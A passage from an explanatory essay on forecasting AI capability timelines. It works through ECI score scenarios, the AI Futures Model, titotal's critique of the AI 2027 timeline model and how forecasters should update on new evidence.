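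LEAP could help separate errors about existing ability from errors about the rate of progress by asking its members every December how many points the ECI frontier will gain in the coming year. Telling them the current score first would remove most of the errors about existing ability. Several years of answers would then show whether the panel kept underestimating the rate after seeing its earlier mistakes.

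## How to forecast progress when the rate may change

A single trend line gives a single date, which is right only if the rate of progress stays the same. When the rate may change, a forecaster can consider each kind of change separately and combine them at the end:

1. Choose a scale and a target score.
2. Fit several curves to past scores, and test each on scores it has not seen.
3. List the ways progress could go: a steady rate, a slowdown, a jump, a lasting rise in the rate, or a rate that keeps rising.
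4. Tie each one to inputs such as compute, research labour or learning ability.
5. Give each one a probability.
6. Convert the result to a range of dates.
7. Write down in advance what would change the probabilities.

### Choosing a target and testing the curves

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the ECI frontier will reach 197. GPT-6 Astra put it at 167 in September 2026, so the target is 30 points away. Nobody has established which ECI score corresponds to Competent or Expert AGI, so 197 is arbitrary. But 30 points is a meaningful distance, because the frontier gained about that much in the two years from o1-mini to Astra.

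Astra also provides a small test of the curves. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models uses data only up to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Extended to Astra's release on 3 September, it predicts 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. If the rate had doubled in June, the prediction would be about 168.5. If it had instead started growing by 50% a year in June, the prediction would be 165.4, almost the same as for a steady rate.

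To score the curves, the forecaster compares how probable each one made the actual result. Astra's score of 167 is about halfway between the steady and doubled predictions. With a typical error of 2.7 points, which roughly matches Epoch AI's interval, the result is only about 5% more probable under the doubled rate. Someone who thought a steady rate was four times as likely as a doubled one should now think the steady rate is 3.8 times as likely. This method also penalizes vague predictions, because a very wide prediction assigns little probability to any particular score.

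One new model is too little data to choose a curve. Even when Epoch AI tested eight curves on many unseen scores, it did not rule out several with a rising rate. Forecasters therefore also have to consider what could cause each kind of change.

### Tying each possibility to a cause

| Possibility | What could cause it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | compute, labour and better methods keep contributing as they do now | several records in a row on the same side of the line |
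| Slowdown | compute grows more slowly, or reinforcement learning can no longer outgrow the training budget | new records stay on the old line |
| Jump | one unusually large training run, or better learning that opens up a backlog of tasks | later models keep pulling further ahead of the old line |
| Lasting rise | each new skill becomes cheaper to teach, once | the yearly gain falls back, or keeps growing |
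| Rising rate | AI research speeds itself up, or each skill learned makes the next one cheaper | the yearly gain levels off |

A steady trend also depends on its inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Applied to OpenAI's projection of its own compute, this theory has models reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. The experimental evidence for the theory is limited, but forecasters who extend a past trend should still check whether its inputs can keep growing at the same pace.

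A forecast must also estimate how learning ability affects the rate of progress. Suppose half of the yearly 14 points comes from teaching models new skills one at a time, and better learning halves the cost of each skill. The same budget would then produce 14 points from teaching instead of 7, raising the total to 21. If only a tenth of the gain came from teaching, the total would rise to 15.4. The effect therefore depends on how much the cost of teaching currently limits progress, which outsiders can only guess.

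### From probabilities to a range of dates

The calculation for the 30-point target is simple when the rate is constant: 30 / 14 is about 2.1 years. If the rate starts at 14 points a year and grows continuously by 50% a year, the time is

t = ln(1 + 30 × ln(1.5) / 14) / ln(1.5) ≈ 1.5 years

The table gives made-up probabilities for two forecasters. The cautious one relies mainly on the public ECI, which shows no clear second bend. The other gives more weight to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled. Every change starts in September 2026.

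| Possibility | Years to gain 30 points | Date | Cautious forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown to 8 points a year | 3.8 | June 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| Steady 14 points a year | 2.1 | October 2028 | 50% | 20% |
| Jump of 6 points, then 14 a year | 1.7 | May 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 14 points a year, growing by 50% a year | 1.5 | March 2028 | 10% | 30% |
| Doubled rate of 28 points a year | 1.1 | September 2027 | 5% | 30% |

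None of these times is exact. If each has a standard deviation of 15%, combining the rows gives the following forecasts.

| Result | Cautious forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | October 2028 | March 2028 |
| 80% range | early 2028 to mid-2030 | September 2027 to January 2029 |
| Chance of reaching 197 within two years | 44% | 79% |

The two median dates are only about six months apart, but one forecaster's chance of reaching the target within two years is nearly twice the other's. Both forecasters use the same scores and arithmetic, so the whole difference comes from the probabilities they assign. Reporting only the medians would hide most of this disagreement.

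The forecast also depends on when the rate changes and how far away the target is. If the rate doubled a year later, in September 2027, the frontier would take about 1.6 years to reach 197, almost the same as with a steadily rising rate. A rate growing by 50% a year would reach a target more than about 87 points away sooner than a rate that doubled once.

### The AI Futures model

Detailed models replace some of these hand-picked rates with estimates of what drives them. One of the most developed is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025 by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It has three stages:

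1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff.
2. AI automates research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a system that can make all the company's human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself with no further need for human researchers, possibly reaching superintelligence.

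In the first stage, the modellers extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then use this to set the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly compute, human labour and AI assistance could supply that effective compute. The required horizon is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

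By default, the model also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The modellers expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which they treat as an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point. But this argument depends on what the horizon measures. METR bases it on the share of tasks an AI completes, whether or not people would do better, so an AI could outperform everyone and still have a finite horizon. Even if the argument is right, doublings may not have started getting easier yet.

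With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a purely exponential trend instead of progressively easier doublings delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the exponential forecast back to 2030. A forecaster could therefore get an early date either from easier doublings or from the faster recent trend. Kokotajlo leaned against treating the recent speed-up as a sign of easier doublings, partly because it also appeared on benchmarks where nobody expects doublings to get easier.

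METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. It reports that changing one setting, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to check, but it may leave out something important.

After the Automated Coder, the most important question is whether progress in AI research keeps speeding up. In the AI Futures model with median settings, better research taste alone can't sustain the acceleration without extra compute or better coding, because each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* measures something different,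 but its median estimate implies acceleration. It puts r at 1.2, and r has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

The modellers also use judgement to adjust the results. Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The range extends so late partly because growth in compute and human labour slows in later years, so AI that hasn't reached the target by then could take much longer.

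According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also added two ways to estimate the effective compute required, one from company revenue and one from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The AI Futures Project models growth in uplift minus one, so going from 1.2 to 1.4 to 1.8 counts as two doublings. This growth is roughly exponential at first and then speeds up. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to the effect the model needs, but it is much harder to measure, as METR found when it had trouble recruiting developers for its own trial.

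### When a curve fixes its own date

The model replaced an earlier one that accompanied *AI 2027* and drew detailed criticism from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist. One version of the earlier model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In its superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The total time for any number of doublings is then a sum that can't exceed a fixed limit:

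4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts, so the current ability of AI barely affects the forecast date. Suppose an AI coder needs a horizon of 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. Starting from 15 minutes, that takes ten doublings and 29 months. A model with a horizon a thousand times shorter, about one second, would need 20 doublings and take 39.5 months, only about ten months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the weaker start would add 45 months.

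A forecaster can still use a curve that goes to infinity by stopping once it reaches the target. The more serious problem is that the assumed 10% largely determines the date. Assuming 5% instead would move the limit from 45 months to 90. The original version treated the 10% as certain, and titotal found little evidence for it. METR's data at the time covered 11 models, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

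titotal also found that the model probably counted some acceleration twice. The modellers started with a curve that already bent upward, then sped it up further because AI would help with research. Even the version they called exponential became superexponential once they added this help. titotal checked the assumption by running the model backwards. The result implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the modellers had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

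Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said that requiring data for every factor would force them to leave out important ones. They also argued that the case for easier doublings is stronger at long horizons. For example, going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. That is plausible, but it supports a curve that starts to bend later, and forecasters still have to judge when.

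An update in mid-2025 treated the 10% as uncertain and allowed the bend to start later. The December model made larger changes, which moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The earlier model had left out the growing difficulty of research and contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. The rest came from revised settings, slower growth in compute and staff, and including the compute that experiments need.

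These changes dealt with much of the double counting, but METR's range of 2028 to 2049 shows that the assumed curve can still determine the date. A forecaster who uses such a curve should also publish the result without it, as Kokotajlo did.

### Adding learning ability

A forecast should give faster progress a higher probability if systems get better at learning in ways that could affect the rate of progress. Three kinds of evidence are especially relevant.

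*Lasting learning in ordinary use*, such as a model needing fewer corrections the longer a company uses it, would be stronger evidence of acceleration if it helped with new tasks. If it saved effort only on repeated tasks, the model would be more valuable to customers, but the next skill would take as much effort to teach as before.

Needing *fewer examples per task* is weaker evidence, because systems have already improved enormously on the ARC tests without a clear second bend in the public ECI. It would be stronger evidence if the tasks were unlike anything in training and the system didn't need much more computation per example. Kokotajlo also wants to know how steeply a model's performance rises as it spends more time on a task, and how closely this matches the human pattern.

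*Less human effort per new field* is the indicator closest to the mechanism that could raise the rate. Suppose a developer needs 50 staff for a year to make a model useful in accounting, then 25 for a similar result in insurance, and 12 in logistics. If the fields are equally hard and the later teams didn't simply reuse the first team's tools, this would be strong evidence that learning a new field now takes less human effort. A single fall in effort would suggest a lasting rise in the rate, while repeated falls would suggest that the rate keeps rising.

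A forecaster can include an advance that hasn't happened yet by giving it a chance of arriving each year. Suppose lasting learning would double the rate from 14 points a year to 28, and has a 20% chance of arriving in any year. At the old rate, the frontier would reach 197 in 2.1 years. The advance has only a 38% chance of arriving before then, so the median date stays the same, and the average date is less than three months earlier. With a 50% yearly chance, the median time falls to about 1.6 years. For a target this close, even an advance that doubles the rate changes the forecast little unless it is likely to arrive soon.

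Progress could also speed up without this advance. Kokotajlo considers the lack of lasting learning and the need for so much data the two most plausible limitations of current AI, but he isn't sure that automating AI research requires overcoming either. Developers might compensate by giving models large stores of notes, updating their weights regularly and training them on the experience of many deployed agents. He expects that automated research would then soon produce better learning methods. A forecast therefore shouldn't assume that every kind of acceleration requires lasting learning.

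### Counting each gain once

The rate of 14 points a year already includes any effect of recent improvements in learning. If better in-context learning accounts for three of those points, adding three more for the same improvement would count it twice. The forecast rate should rise only if learning improves further.

The effects of better learning and research automation can also overlap, so a forecast that adds them may count the same gain twice. Suppose the current rate is 14 points a year, and a forecaster expects better learning to add 7 and AI research assistance to add another 7. If the two effects are separate, the new rate is 28 points a year. But if learning helps only by making the research assistants more useful, both figures may describe the same 7 points. The new rate would then be 21 points a year, and gaining 30 points would take about 1.4 years rather than 1.1.

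Evidence can also overlap. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress is about to rise, and a new model then does well on three learning tests. Suppose also that each result is three times as likely if the rate is about to rise as if it isn't. If the results are treated as independent, the chance rises to 87%. If all three reflect the same underlying improvement, they count as little more than one result, and one result would raise the chance to 43%. Three tests of one model usually overlap in this way, especially if the developer trained the model for that kind of test.

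titotal's check is useful here. The forecaster can run the finished model backwards and compare it with past scores and past estimates of how much AI helped. If the model implies a large speed-up in years when nobody found one, it has probably counted something twice or given it too much weight.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Almost any new score is easy to explain after seeing it, so forecasters should decide in advance which results would change their forecasts. Kokotajlo partly did this in December 2025, when he said that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he or a colleague added that a clearly superexponential METR trend would move the dates much earlier.

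In the ECI example, each possibility predicts a different record for September 2027. Suppose the record turns out to be 185 and the typical error is 3 points. The forecasters multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely a record of 185 was under it, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Possibility | Predicted record | Cautious forecaster, before and after | Second forecaster, before and after |
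|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 175 | 20% to under 1% | 5% to under 1% |
| Steady rate | 181 | 50% to 48% | 20% to 17% |
| Jump within the year | 187 | 15% to 28% | 15% to 24% |
| Rising rate | 184 | 10% to 23% | 30% to 59% |
| Doubled rate | 195 | 5% to under 1% | 30% to under 1% |

A year of data would nearly rule out the slowdown and the doubled rate, but the forecasters would still disagree about whether progress was steady or accelerating. To distinguish the two, they could agree now on a second test that doesn't use the ECI, such as whether developers need less human effort to teach a model each new field. They could also agree to check the record again in September 2028, when a steady rate would put it at 195, a jump at 201 and a rising rate at 210.
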